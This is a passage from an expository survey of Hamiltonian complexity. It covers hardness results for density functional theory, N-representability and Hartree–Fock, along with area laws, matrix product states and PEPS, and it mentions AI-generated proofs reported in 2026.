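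A uniform interaction can still distinguish left from right, or one axis of a lattice from another, while many physical laws have no preferred direction. In *The rotation-invariant Hamiltonian problem is QMA_EXP-complete*, Nelson and Gottesman (2025) showed that the problem remains hard when the interaction must also be the same in every direction. This was not clear in advance, because symmetry can make problems easier. In a lattice of very high dimension, each particle has many neighbors and cannot be strongly entangled with all of them. In the limit of infinitely many dimensions, the ground state has no entanglement.

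Nelson and Gottesman proved that the problem is QMA_EXP-complete in any fixed number of dimensions. Their interaction divides the lattice into stripes along which a computation can run. Each site has one of three colors and two additional qubits, and neighbors of the same color have the lowest energy if they share a maximally entangled pair of qubits. A qubit can be maximally entangled with only one other, so each site can have at most two neighbors of its own color, and sites of the same color form chains. Further rules on neighboring sites keep the chains straight. The construction needs entanglement, because the version with full rotation symmetry is in P if the rules concern only colors and other classical labels.

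The thresholds in this theorem differ by one unit of energy however large the lattice is, so the precision relative to the total energy becomes polynomially finer as the lattice grows. The interaction is also highly artificial. Each site needs 36 states for the labels and qubits of one set of stripes alone, before counting those that carry out the computation, and no known material has an interaction of this form. The theorem shows that a crystal's symmetry does not guarantee that its ground state is easy to compute, but it does not show that any actual crystal is hard.

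### Infinite lattices

In 2015 Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide, for every uniform interaction between neighbors on an infinite square lattice, whether the system has a spectral gap. They built interactions whose ground state contains the history of a computer program, so that whether the system has a gap depends on whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. The 2015 theorem does not carry over to finite samples, because the Hamiltonian of a finite lattice is a finite matrix, and a computer with enough time can find its eigenvalues to any desired precision. But no algorithm can bound in advance how large a sample must be before its behavior reveals that of the infinite lattice. A program may run for an extremely long time before it stops, and a lattice too small to contain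 the whole run looks the same as one on which the program never stops.

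## 2007 to 2014: why an efficient universal density functional would be too powerful

The hard systems described so far consist of spins or of artificial particles on a lattice. The first hardness results for electrons came from density functional theory, the most widely used method for computing the energies of molecules and materials. The theory replaces the wavefunction with the electron density $n(x)$, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point in space. On the coarse grid described earlier, storing the density of ten electrons takes 1,000 numbers, compared with $10^{30}$ for their wavefunction.

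Siedentop (2022), in *Mathematical Elements of Density Functional Theory*, traces the idea of calculating energy from electron density to Llewellyn Thomas and Enrico Fermi, who wrote an approximate formula for atoms two years after Heisenberg's founding paper on quantum mechanics. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn argued that an exact formula must exist. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved, in a paper circulated in 2007 and published in 2009, that no efficient algorithm can evaluate the exact formula for every density unless every problem in QMA has an efficient solution.

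### What the density determines

The external potential $v(x)$ is the energy of one electron at $x$ due to the attraction of the nuclei. By the Hohenberg–Kohn theorem, the ground-state density determines $v$ up to an added constant. Since $v$ fixes the Hamiltonian, the ground-state density in principle determines every property of the system, including its excited states.

*The Structure of Density-Potential Mapping. Part I* (Penz, Tellgren and colleagues, 2023) divides the proof into two steps. The energy of a state with density $n$ is the sum of its kinetic energy, its repulsion energy and its energy $\int v(x)\,n(x)\,dx$ in the external potential. Suppose two potentials $v_1$ and $v_2$ have ground states with the same density. All states with that density have the same external potential energy in $v_1$, so the ground state for $v_1$ must have the least kinetic plus repulsion energy among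 them. The same holds for $v_2$, so a ground state with that density for either potential is also a ground state for the other.

For the second step, let $\psi$ be a wavefunction that is a ground state for both. Subtracting one Schrödinger equation from the other cancels the kinetic energy and the repulsion, which leaves

$$\Big[\sum_{j=1}^N \big(v_1(x_j) - v_2(x_j)\big)\Big]\psi = C\,\psi$$

for some constant $C$. Wherever $\psi$ is not zero, the sum in brackets must equal $C$. Moving one electron while the others stay in place changes only one term of the sum, so $v_1 - v_2$ must have the same value everywhere.

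Nothing in this proof helps anyone calculate an energy from a density. Siedentop remarks that Hohenberg and Kohn claimed only that their functional exists and offered no construction of it. (A functional is a rule that assigns a number to a function, here an energy to a density.)

### A functional defined by a search

Mel Levy in 1979 and Elliott Lieb in 1983 gave the functional an explicit definition:

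$$F[n] = \min_{\Gamma \to n} \mathrm{Tr}\big[(T+W)\,\Gamma\big].$$

Here $T$ is the kinetic energy, $W$ is the repulsion between electrons, and $\Gamma$ ranges over all $N$-electron states with density $n$, including statistical mixtures of wavefunctions. $F[n]$ is thus the least kinetic plus repulsion energy that electrons with density $n$ can have. The nuclei do not appear in the definition, so the same $F$ serves for every molecule, and for this reason chemists call it universal. The ground-state energy in a potential $v$ is

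$$E[v] = \min_{n}\Big(F[n] + \int v(x)\,n(x)\,dx\Big).$$

This formula splits the search for the lowest-energy state into two stages. The first finds the best state for each density, and the second finds the best density.

For a single electron there is no repulsion, and the minimum has a closed form, $F[n] = \tfrac12\int|\nabla\sqrt{n}|^2dx$. Take the densities $n(r) = (\zeta^3/\pi)\,e^{-2\zeta r}$, where a larger $\zeta$ packs the electron more tightly around the nucleus. For these, $F = \zeta^2/2$ whatever the nucleus, and the attraction to a nucleus of charge $Z$ adds $-Z\zeta$. The total is lowest at $\zeta = Z$, where it equals $-Z^2/2$. This gives the exact energies, $-0.5$ hartree for hydrogen and $-2$ hartrees for a helium nucleus with one electron.

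Nobody knows such a formula for many electrons, and carrying out the search in the definition means searching the enormous space of $N$-electron states that the density was supposed to avoid. The definition does suggest approximations, because any state with density $n$ gives an upper bound on $F[n]$. Siedentop describes an early example for $N$ electrons on a line, without repulsion or spin. Let $Y(x)$ be the fraction of the density to the left of $x$, and use the orbitals

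$$\phi_k(x) = \sqrt{Y'(x)}\;e^{2\pi i (k-a) Y(x)}, \qquad k = 1,\dots,N,$$

where $a$ is an adjustable number. Each orbital has density $Y' = n/N$, so together they have density $n$, whatever $n$ is. Their kinetic energy is a simple integral, and choosing the best $a$ gives the tightest bound of this kind.

In practice chemists use a method that Kohn and Lu Sham introduced in 1965. They replace the real electrons with imaginary ones that do not repel each other, and adjust the potential so that both have the same density. This leaves a smaller unknown part of $F$, the exchange-correlation energy, which chemists approximate. In *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013), Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete note that the search for better approximations has produced hundreds of functionals. Vitaly Rassolov and Sophya Garashchuk conjectured in 2008 that the exact functional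 is intractable.

### From spins to electrons in a magnetic field

Schuch and Verstraete first prove that finding the ground-state energy of electrons in a varying magnetic field is QMA-hard. They start from two-qubit Hamiltonians already known to be QMA-complete. Each term has the form $J_{ij}A_iB_j$, where $A$ and $B$ can be any of the Pauli operators $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, and the strengths $J_{ij}$ encode the problem. A chain of Karp reductions turns these into a Heisenberg model, then a Hubbard model, and finally electrons moving in continuous space.

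In the Heisenberg model every bond has the same interaction, $XX + YY + ZZ$, with the same strength. The only thing left to vary is the magnetic field on each spin, so the reduction has to move the problem from the bonds into the fields. It uses perturbation gadgets like Oliveira and Terhal's, in which two spins interact through an extra one, the mediator. A field of strength $\Delta$ holds the mediator in one direction, and brief flips through bonds of strength $\lambda$ give its neighbors an effective interaction with a strength of order $\lambda^2/\Delta$. The direction of the field determines which interaction this is:

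- If the mediator has a Heisenberg bond on each side and its field points along $z$, the $ZZ$ parts cannot flip it. The neighbors interact through $XX + YY$.
- A mediator with $XX + YY$ bonds and a field along $y$ flips only through the $X$ parts, which leaves $XX$. Other directions give $YY$ or $ZZ$ in the same way.
- A mediator with an $XX$ bond on one side and a $YY$ bond on the other produces the interaction $X_iY_j$, with strength $2b_xb_y\lambda^2/\Delta$, where $(b_x, b_y, b_z)$ is the direction of the field. Turning the field gives any strength from $-\lambda^2/\Delta$ to $+\lambda^2/\Delta$.

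Each layer of mediators doubles the number of bonds, so three layers turn one original coupling into eight Heisenberg bonds. An interaction such as $X_iX_j$ needs a fourth layer, because a single mediator can produce it with only one sign. Four layers use $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15$ mediators, the number Whitfield and colleagues give in their 2012 review for the full transformation.

Each successive layer of mediators requires much larger energy scales. A mediator's error is about $\lambda^3/\Delta^2$. To produce an interaction of strength 1 with an error of 1%, the innermost layer needs $\lambda = 100$ and $\Delta = 10^4$. The next layer has to produce bonds of strength 100 with the same absolute error, which takes $\lambda = 10^6$ and $\Delta = 10^{10}$. The third needs $\lambda = 10^{14}$ and $\Delta = 10^{22}$. In a large system, the permitted error per gadget is also much smaller than 1%. According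 to the 2012 review, the fields on the last set of mediators grow as nearly the 100th power of the system's size, so doubling the system multiplies them by about $10^{30}$. This growth is still polynomial, so the reduction counts as efficient.

The step to the Hubbard model is standard solid-state physics. Electrons sit on a lattice with one electron per site on average. They hop between neighboring sites with strength $t$, and the energy rises by $U$ when two occupy the same site. If $U$ is much larger than $t$, each site holds exactly one electron, and only its spin is free. Two neighboring electrons with opposite spins can lower their energy slightly by hopping briefly onto the same site, but two with the same spin cannot share the orbital. The energy of the pair's singlet state therefore drops by about $4t^2/U$, while the energies of the three symmetric states stay the same. This energy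 difference is equivalent to a Heisenberg interaction between the spins.

The last step, from the Hubbard model to electrons in continuous space, was already familiar as an approximation, but a reduction needs a bound on the error. Schuch and Verstraete began with an exactly solvable model of non-interacting electrons in a periodic row of infinitely narrow potential wells. They then added spin and repulsion and adjusted the distance between the wells until only electrons in the same well repelled each other appreciably. Each well has a single bound orbital, so the low-energy states match those of the Hubbard model to within a controllable error.

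### What an efficient program for F could do

With a program that evaluates $F$ efficiently on any density, one can find the ground-state energy of the electrons just described by minimizing $F[n] + \int v\,n\,dx$ over all densities. The integral is easy to compute because it is over three-dimensional space, however many electrons there are. A magnetic field acts on the electrons' spins here, so the functional must also take the spin components of the density as input. Fields can also drive currents, which are not part of the density, but Whitfield and colleagues explained in 2013 that currents are negligible in these instances because they are insulators with one localized electron per site.

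Minimizing over many variables can be hard in its own right, because a search can get stuck in a local minimum. That cannot happen here, because $F$ is convex. Take the best states for two densities $n_1$ and $n_2$ and mix them with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. The mixture has density $pn_1 + (1-p)n_2$, and its energy is the corresponding average. $F$ is the lowest energy of any state with that density, so

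$$F[pn_1 + (1-p)n_2] \le p\,F[n_1] + (1-p)\,F[n_2].$$

Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. Standard algorithms enclose the minimum in a region, find the downhill direction near the region's center, and discard the uphill part. The number of function evaluations they need grows only polynomially with the number of variables and the digits of precision.

The search must also stay among densities that electrons can have, and this too is easy to check. Such a density must be nonnegative, integrate to $N$ and have a finite value of $\int|\nabla\sqrt n|^2dx$. Lieb showed that every density meeting these conditions comes from some $N$-electron state with finite kinetic energy.

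Everything outside $F$ is therefore easy, but the resulting energy is QMA-hard to find, so the difficulty must lie in $F$. The argument is a Turing reduction because it calls the program many times.

In the 2012 review, Whitfield and colleagues state the evaluation of $F$ as a promise problem. Given the number of electrons, a density and a trial energy, the task is to decide whether $F[n]$ lies above or below the trial energy, with a promise gap of at least one over a polynomial in $N$. This problem is also in QMA, since Arthur can measure the energy of a state that Merlin sends and subtract the part due to the field. It is therefore QMA-complete, so even quantum computers are unlikely to solve every instance efficiently. If an ordinary computer could, P would equal QMA and therefore also NP. The same consequence would follow from any formula for $F$ that an ordinary computer can evaluate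 in polynomial time, whether it was derived, guessed or fitted to data.

Lieb found a formula in the opposite direction, which *Multistate Density Functional Theory* gives as

$$F[n] = \sup_v\Big(E[v] - \int v(x)\,n(x)\,dx\Big).$$

The universal functional $F$ can be written as a maximum over potentials, so anyone who could compute ground-state energies for every potential could in principle recover $F$. The functional and the energies contain the same information, and switching from one to the other does not remove the difficulty.

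Whitfield and colleagues argue in the 2012 review that a fixed error is usually enough for hardness, so the theorem does not necessarily exempt chemists just because chemical accuracy stays the same as molecules grow. The total energy grows with the number of terms in the Hamiltonian, so a fixed error becomes a shrinking fraction of it. In Schuch and Verstraete's instances, however, a promise gap of 1 kilocalorie per mole would require fields stronger by an enormous power of the system's size.

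### Checking a description of electron pairs

The two-electron reduced density matrix is a description intermediate between the wavefunction and the density. The electronic Hamiltonian contains only terms that involve one or two electrons, so the energy depends only on how pairs of electrons behave. Charles Coulson complained in 1960 that "wave functions tell us more than we need to know". For $M$ orbitals, the two-electron reduced density matrix is a table of about $M^4$ numbers, and the energy is a weighted sum of its entries. Minimizing this sum is easy if one knows which tables are allowed.

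A table can look reasonable for every pair without describing any possible state of all the electrons. Three ordinary $\pm1$ spins show the problem. For each pair separately, some distribution makes the two spins always opposite. If all three pairs could be opposite at once, the energy $S_1S_2 + S_2S_3 + S_1S_3$ would be $-3$. But three spins with two possible values cannot all differ, so the true minimum is $-1$. A search that does not exclude impossible tables therefore returns energies that are too low. Deciding whether a given table comes from a real $N$-electron state is the $N$-representability problem.

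In *N-representability is QMA-complete* (2007), Liu, Christandl and Verstraete proved that telling allowed tables from impossible ones is as hard as finding the ground-state energy. They represented each qubit by one electron that can occupy either of two orbitals, and added a large energy penalty for any pair of orbitals that does not hold exactly one electron. Two-qubit terms then become two-electron terms, so the energy is a weighted sum of the table's entries. The allowed tables form a convex set, since a mixture of two states has the average of their tables. The ellipsoid method can minimize a weighted sum over such a set using only a yes/no test of whether a table is allowed. The method tolerates wrong answers very close to the boundary if the set is not too thin, and Liu and colleagues proved that this set contains a ball whose radius shrinks only polynomially. An efficient test would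 therefore give the ground-state energy of any Hamiltonian made of two-qubit terms.

The problem is in QMA because Merlin can send many copies of the $N$-electron state. Arthur counts the electrons in each copy, measures randomly chosen pair properties and compares the results with the table. As in the local Hamiltonian problem, entangling the copies does not help Merlin.

The difficulty of the problem depends greatly on how much of the table is specified. For one-electron density matrices it is easy, because one only needs to check that the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $N$. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the extreme cases being ground states of electrons that do not interact. If the input gives only the probability, for each pair of orbitals, that both are occupied, the problem contains the Ising spin glass and is NP-hard. With the full two-electron table, it is QMA-complete.

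| Description of the electrons | Size | Checking that it is valid | Computing the energy from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavefunction | Exponential in $N$ | Easy for its size | Easy for its size |
| Two-electron density matrix | About $M^4$ numbers | QMA-complete | Easy |
| Density (with spin) | A few numbers per site or grid point | Easy | QMA-complete |

Liu and colleagues allow the table to come from a statistical mixture of wavefunctions, but an isolated molecule is in a pure state, described by a single wavefunction. Arthur has trouble checking purity because Merlin can entangle the copies. If two Merlins who share no entanglement each send a copy, Arthur can compare them with the swap test, a quantum operation that two copies reliably pass only if they are in the same pure state. This puts the pure-state problem in QMA(2), the class of problems with two unentangled proofs. Liu and colleagues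 asked whether the problem is complete for a class of that kind.

In *The Pure-State Consistency of Local Density Matrices Problem*, Kamminga and Rudolph (2024) proved that the pure-state problem is complete for a new class between QMA and QMA(2), and that this class lies within PSPACE. This is evidence that the problem is not complete for QMA(2), whose best known upper bound is the larger class NEXP, in which proofs may be exponentially long. Their proof of the PSPACE bound treats the real and imaginary parts of Merlin's state as exponentially many unknowns. Arthur makes only polynomially many checks, each of which gives a quadratic equation in those unknowns, and an algorithm can test in polynomial memory whether these equations have a solution. Kamminga and Rudolph also strengthened Liu and colleagues' theorem for mixtures by replacing its Turing reduction with a Karp reduction.

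The distinction between pure and mixed states also matters for the universal functional. If the search in the definition of $F$ covers only single wavefunctions, as in Levy's original version, $F$ is no longer convex and the downhill search over densities can fail. Even so, an NP machine with access to this pure-state functional could solve every problem in QMA. A prover could supply the density that minimizes the energy, and the checker would only need to use the functional to compute the energy of that density.

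### Hartree–Fock and approximate functionals

These theorems concern exact descriptions. Schuch and Verstraete also studied the Hartree–Fock approximation, which keeps only the best single configuration. In an appendix that they left out of the published paper, they proved that finding the lowest Hartree–Fock energy is NP-complete.

The proof translates Barahona's two-layer Ising model into electrons. Each Ising spin becomes a pair of orbitals that share one electron, and the value of the spin depends on which of the two the electron occupies. If $n_{i\uparrow}$ and $n_{i\downarrow}$ are the numbers of electrons in the two orbitals, the Ising coupling becomes

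$$S_iS_j = (n_{i\uparrow} - n_{i\downarrow})(n_{j\uparrow} - n_{j\downarrow}),$$

which involves only two electrons at a time. A penalty of order $N^2$ keeps two electrons out of the same pair. The ground state assigns every electron to a definite orbital, so Hartree–Fock can represent it exactly, and finding the best configuration solves the Ising problem. The problem is in NP because Merlin can send the orbitals and an ordinary computer can quickly calculate their energy.

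These instances have no strong correlation. A single configuration describes the ground state exactly, and the only difficulty is finding it among exponentially many. This gives a theoretical reason for the convergence failures chemists see in practice. A Hartree–Fock program improves its orbitals step by step. Each step is fast, but no polynomial number of steps can be enough in every case unless P equals NP.

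Whitfield and colleagues showed in 2013 that Kohn–Sham calculations with an approximate functional are also NP-complete in the worst case. These calculations also search for the best single configuration. An approximation therefore lowers the difficulty from QMA to NP, because an ordinary computer can check the answer, but it does not guarantee an efficient calculation. The proof allows the Hamiltonian's coefficients to be chosen freely, so it does not show that any functional in common use is hard to minimize for real molecules.

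### How much the theorem rules out

The popular account of the 2009 theorem comes from a Max Planck Institute of Quantum Optics press release, *The uncalculability of electron systems* (2009). It says that for the systems in the proof "it is fundamentally impossible to compute the functional", and that this explains why researchers need more specific approximations. "Impossible" is too strong, because in a finite basis set a computer with enough time can carry out the search that defines $F$ to any desired precision, and for a few electrons this is practical. The theorem concerns how the computing time grows with system size, and it depends on the unproved conjecture that QMA contains problems without efficient solutions.

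The systems in the proof are also unusual. Whitfield and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that their difficulty comes from magnetic fields that vary from site to site, while the wells that attract the electrons are all identical. In a molecule, the nuclei differ in charge and position, and there is usually no magnetic field that changes from atom to atom. At the time nobody had proved hardness for electrons in an electric potential alone, although Whitfield and colleagues believed that such a proof existed. Sandia National Laboratories' *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* describes a later proof that works without these magnetic fields for electrons restricted to a fixed set of orbitals.

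Whitfield and colleagues added a limit that would remain even without the fields. They wrote that a worst-case theorem establishes that a boundary exists but "does not give any indication of the distance from the wall". The proof does not show whether the molecules that chemists study are near the hard instances, and the authors stressed that numerical methods had been very successful regardless.

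Approximate functionals can therefore work well without contradicting the theorem. Suppose a functional gives accurate energies for every stable organic molecule. Using it to solve QMA problems would require evaluating it on the densities that the downhill search visits in one of Schuch and Verstraete's lattices. These lattices encode checking circuits by pinning electrons with enormous, precisely adjusted fields. Accuracy for molecules does not guarantee accuracy for these densities, which the reduction requires.

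Some restricted families have explicit functionals. The one-electron formula above is exact for every one-electron density. For atoms, Siedentop notes that the relative error in the energy given by Thomas and Fermi's formula tends to zero as the nuclear charge increases, though the total energy grows without limit. Both results are consistent with the theorem, since the first covers only one electron and the second does not reach the precision that the hardness proof needs.

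The same applies to a functional fitted to computed energies by machine learning. The theorem rules out an efficient functional that is accurate for every density, but it does not limit how large a family of real molecules a learned functional might cover.

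## 1996 to 2026: conditions that make ground states tractable

The hard instances described so far carry a computation across the whole system, so the state at one end depends on details of the Hamiltonian at the other. Most solids and stable molecules do not behave this way. In 1996 Walter Kohn called electrons in ordinary matter nearsighted, arguing that the electron density around a point barely changes when distant nuclei move or change charge, however drastically, as long as the energy of adding or removing an electron stays the same.

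How quickly the response dies out depends on the spectral gap. For electrons that do not repel each other, let $h$ be the one-electron matrix on a lattice, with nonzero entries only between neighboring sites. The electrons fill every orbital below the gap, and their density follows from the matrix $P = f(h)$, where $f(E)$ is 1 for energies below the gap and 0 for energies above it. If a polynomial of degree $k$ approximates $f$, the same polynomial in $h$ has no entries between sites more than $k$ steps apart. The entries of $P$ between those sites are therefore no larger than the error of the approximation at the orbital energies. Since there are no orbitals inside the gap, the polynomial can fall gradually from 1 to 0 there, and the error shrinks exponentially with $k$. If the gap is a tenth as wide as the whole range of energies, the error falls tenfold for roughly every 23 steps. A metal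 has no gap in which the polynomial can make this gradual fall, so the response falls off only as a power of the distance.

Kohn used nearsightedness to propose a density functional method whose computing time grows in proportion to the number of atoms, because the calculation for each region needs only its surroundings. In 2004 Matthew Hastings proved that a gap makes correlations decay exponentially with distance in lattice models whose particles interact over short distances. Electrons repel one another over long distances, so nearsightedness in real matter also depends on the electrons screening one another's charge.

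### Entanglement across a boundary

Weak correlations at a distance suggest that two halves of a system are entangled mainly near the border between them. To measure the entanglement, one writes the state as a sum $\sum_i \sqrt{p_i}\,|l_i\rangle|r_i\rangle$, where the $|l_i\rangle$ are orthogonal states of the left half and the $|r_i\rangle$ are orthogonal states of the right. The number of terms is the Schmidt rank, and the entanglement entropy is $S = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. A random state of 100 qubits has an entropy of almost 50 bits between its two halves. A family of states obeys an area law if the entropy is at most a constant times the size of the border, however large the two sides are.

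On a chain, the border is a single bond, so an area law means the entropy stays below a fixed number however long the chain is. Hastings proved this in 2007 for every chain with short-range interactions and a constant spectral gap. *A 1D Area Law for Gapped Local Hamiltonians* (2018) states the result as $S \le O(1)$ at every cut, where the constant depends on the gap $\Delta$ and the number $d$ of states per particle. Shiozaki (2026), in *Note*, gives the bound from this type of proof as $\exp[O(\log d/\Delta)]$, so halving the gap squares the bound. After Hastings's proof, Arad, Kitaev, Landau and Vazirani lowered the bound to roughly $(\log d)^3/\Delta$.

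Their method relies on a short algebraic argument. Suppose an operator $K$ leaves the ground state $\Omega$ unchanged, multiplies the length of any state orthogonal to $\Omega$ by at most $\eta$, and raises the Schmidt rank by at most a factor of $D$. Let $\varphi$ be the state with the largest overlap $\mu$ with $\Omega$ among all states without entanglement across the cut.

- $K\varphi$ is a sum of at most $D$ unentangled terms. Each term, scaled to length 1, overlaps $\Omega$ by at most $\mu$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality $K\varphi$, scaled in the same way, overlaps it by at most $\sqrt{D}\,\mu$.
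- Before scaling, the overlap of $K\varphi$ with $\Omega$ is still $\mu$, so the length of $K\varphi$ is at least $1/\sqrt{D}$.
- The squared length is also at most $\mu^2 + \eta^2$. Hence $\mu^2 \ge 1/D - \eta^2$, which is at least $1/(2D)$ if $D\eta^2 \le 1/2$.

Some unentangled state therefore overlaps slightly with the ground state $\Omega$. Applying $K$ repeatedly brings this state closer to $\Omega$. Each application increases the rank by a factor $D$ and reduces the squared error by a factor of at least $2D$. The resulting entropy is at most a constant times $\log D$. *The Rényi area law conjecture is false below α = 1* (Kuwahara, 2026) describes $D\eta^2 \le 1/2$ as the standard condition. To satisfy it on a gapped chain, one takes $K$ to be a polynomial in a modified Hamiltonian, much like the polynomial in $h$ above.

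### Matrix product states

A state with little entanglement at every cut has a short description. In a matrix product state of $n$ qubits, each qubit $j$ has two $D \times D$ matrices, $A_j^0$ and $A_j^1$. The amplitude of a bit string $b_1 b_2 \dots b_n$ is

$$\mathrm{Tr}\big[A_1^{b_1} A_2^{b_2} \cdots A_n^{b_n}\big].$$

With $D = 2$, take $A^0 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ and $A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ for every qubit. The product is zero for any string containing both a 0 and a 1, so the state is an equal superposition of the all-zeros and all-ones strings. The size $D$ of the matrices is called the bond dimension. On an open chain, where the first matrix is a row and the last is a column, the entanglement entropy across any cut is at most $\log_2 D$.

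For $n = 100$ and $D = 32$, the matrices contain $100 \times 2 \times 32^2 = 204{,}800$ numbers and take up less than two megabytes. Writing out the amplitudes would take $2^{100}$ numbers, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A computer can also calculate the energy from the matrices by multiplying along the chain, in a number of steps proportional to $nD^3$. But matrices of this size allow at most five bits of entropy, and representing a random state would take matrices of size $2^{50}$.

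A polynomial bond dimension is enough to approximate the ground state of a gapped chain, so Merlin can send the matrices and Arthur can check the energy without a quantum computer. Hastings's theorem put the problem in NP, as *Computing the Degenerate Ground Space of Gapped Spin Chains in Polynomial Time* (2015) points out, but it did not show how to find the matrices. Physicists had been finding them since 1992 with Steven White's density matrix renormalization group, which improves the matrices one at a time and usually works but can get stuck. The first algorithms guaranteed to succeed took time exponential in the bond dimension.

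In a 2015 paper, Zeph Landau, Umesh Vazirani and Thomas Vidick gave a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the ground state of any chain with a constant gap. Like the Ising-chain algorithm that records the lowest energy for each state of the latest spin, it moves along the chain one particle at a time. It keeps a short list of quantum states of the particles passed so far, chosen so that some combination of them matches the left part of the ground state. Adding a particle lengthens the list, and the algorithm then shortens it by trying different conditions at the cut and solving an easy optimization problem for each. Low entanglement keeps the number of conditions polynomial, and a filter similar to $K$ repairs the error that the shortening introduces.

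### Two dimensions

On a lattice, the border grows with the region, and the argument with $K$ fails. Kuwahara proved that for a border of $A$ sites, an operator accurate enough for the argument can need a rank whose logarithm grows as $A^{4/3}$, faster than the border. In 2022 Anshu, Arad and Gosset came close to an area law for frustration-free lattices, where the ground state minimizes every term of the Hamiltonian separately, but they also assumed a gap on every part of the lattice. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) lists the general case as one of the main open problems in Hamiltonian complexity.

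OpenAI proved it in *A two-dimensional area law from a global spectral gap*, a paper dated September 24, 2026, which one of the company's models produced. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, sets out the hypotheses:

- The system is a finite piece of the square lattice with $q$ states per site.
- Each term of the Hamiltonian has strength at most $J$ and acts within a region of diameter at most $R$.
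- The ground state is unique, and the system as a whole has a spectral gap $\Delta > 0$.

The entropy of every region is then at most $C$ times the number of bonds leaving it, where $C$ depends only on $q$, $R$, $J$ and $\Delta$. The Hamiltonian may be frustrated, vary from place to place and lose its gap when a piece is cut out. The proof shows that $C$ exists, but not its value or how fast it grows as the gap shrinks. Instead of Schmidt ranks, part of the proof tracks how much information a small subsystem shares with each side of the border as the subsystem moves gradually across.

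The two-dimensional counterpart of a matrix product state is a projected entangled-pair state, or PEPS. Each site has a table of $qD^4$ numbers, with one index of size $D$ for each of its four bonds. Cirac and Trivedi (2026) note in *Efficient representations by PEPS* that above one dimension an area law does not by itself guarantee a PEPS of reasonable size. For example, every qubit in an $L \times L$ grid could be 0 except along one row, whose $L$ qubits could be in any state. The entropy of any region, in bits, is at most the length of its border, so the area law holds. Yet describing the row in general takes $2^L$ amplitudes.

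The same arrangement can also produce hard problems, since the row could hold one of the QMA-complete chains. Huang (2014), in *Two-dimensional local Hamiltonian problem with area laws is QMA-complete*, proved that the problem remains QMA-complete when restricted to ground states with area laws. An area law helps mainly when it follows from a spectral gap.

With the gap, OpenAI did obtain a short description. For $L \times L$ grids whose terms act on single sites and neighboring pairs, a companion paper proves that some PEPS with a bond dimension polynomial in $L$ approximates the ground state with an error of at most $1/L$. This is not an efficient algorithm, because the proof does not give a way to find the tables, and having them might not be enough. According to *From Bits to Qubits* (2026), even computing the norm of a PEPS, which is needed to calculate an energy, is #P-hard, meaning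 at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

No efficient algorithm can exist for all gapped lattices unless NP problems have efficient randomized algorithms. The planar magnet in a uniform field, described earlier, has energy levels at least 4 apart at any size, and its ground states are lists of signs with no entanglement, but finding one is NP-hard. Some of these magnets have several ground states, while the area law theorem assumes only one. However, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in the 1980s that a promise of at most one solution does not make NP problems easy.

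It is now less clear how much time such problems need. A subexponential-time algorithm exists for frustration-free lattice systems whose subsystems are all gapped. The argument that no algorithm could be much faster assumed a form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in the results Moon reported.

Even with a constant gap, a ground state can also contain entanglement that barely affects its entropy $S$. Suppose a state has a component of weight $p = 2^{-50}$ that contains 100 maximally entangled pairs across the cut, while the rest is unentangled. The component adds almost nothing to $S$, but the Rényi entropy of order $\tfrac12$, $2\log_2\sum_i\sqrt{p_i}$, which gives small weights more influence, is about 50 bits. Starting from a proposal by the model GPT-6 Astra, Kuwahara constructed gapped lattices in two and more dimensions whose ground states have this kind of entanglement.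 Their ordinary entropy obeys an area law, while every Rényi entropy of order below 1 can grow with the volume. One can still approximate such states well across a given cut, but the resources needed grow faster with the precision than physicists had hoped.

A gap is not necessary for a short description, either. Cirac and Trivedi studied non-interacting electrons that hop on a half-filled square lattice. This system has no gap in the limit of a large lattice, and the entanglement entropy of a region of side $L$ grows as $L\log L$, faster than the length of the region's border. They constructed a PEPS that approximates the ground state with a bond dimension polynomial in the lattice size and the inverse of the error. The energy was already easy to compute because the electrons do not interact, but the example shows that a state can violate the area law and still have a short description.

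### The gap in the hardness proofs

The QMA-hard instances all have spectral gaps that shrink as the system grows. For the history state of a circuit with $T$ gates, the gap is of order $1/T^2$, because the clock behaves like an unbiased random walk. Biasing the walk towards the start can keep the spectral gap constant, but the promise gap then becomes exponentially small and the instance no longer counts for QMA-hardness. For example, if the state's weight halves at every step, only about $10^{-30}$ of it is left after 100 gates. The output term acts at the end of the circuit, so accepting and rejecting circuits differ in energy by about that much.

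Carlos González-Guillén and Toby Cubitt proved in 2018 that any translation of circuits into local Hamiltonians that uses history states, very generally defined, produces some families whose gap closes at least as fast as one over the number of qubits in the circuit. Redesigning the clock cannot prevent this. A proof of QMA-hardness at constant gap would therefore need a method other than history states, and nobody has found one.

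More is known when the gap can shrink polynomially. Aharonov, Ben-Or, Brandão and Sattath showed in 2008, again using randomized reductions, that finding the ground-state energy of a chain with such a gap is hard for QCMA, the version of QMA in which the proof must be an ordinary bit string. They could not extend the result to QMA because the Valiant–Vazirani technique for singling out one solution fails for quantum proofs.

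| Spectral gap | Chains | Two-dimensional lattices |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | In P | NP-hard; QMA-hardness unknown |
| At least one over a polynomial | QCMA-hard; QMA-hardness unknown | QCMA-hard; QMA-hardness unknown |
| No restriction | QMA-complete | QMA-complete |

The hardness results in the first two rows hold under randomized reductions. The first row is often the relevant one in chemistry, because many stable molecules keep a sizeable gap as they grow. However, the algorithms and area laws in that row assume a lattice with short-range terms, so they do not apply directly to molecules.

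### Starting from a good guess

Chemists usually start from an approximate state, which they get from a Hartree–Fock or density functional calculation. The guided local Hamiltonian problem, which Sevag Gharibian and François Le Gall introduced, models this situation. *Physically-Motivated Guiding States for Local Hamiltonians* (Waite, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines the input as a local Hamiltonian scaled so that its energies lie between $-1$ and 1, two thresholds at least one over a polynomial apart, and a short classical description of a guiding state. The guiding state is promised to have a squared overlap of at least $\delta$ with the ground state.

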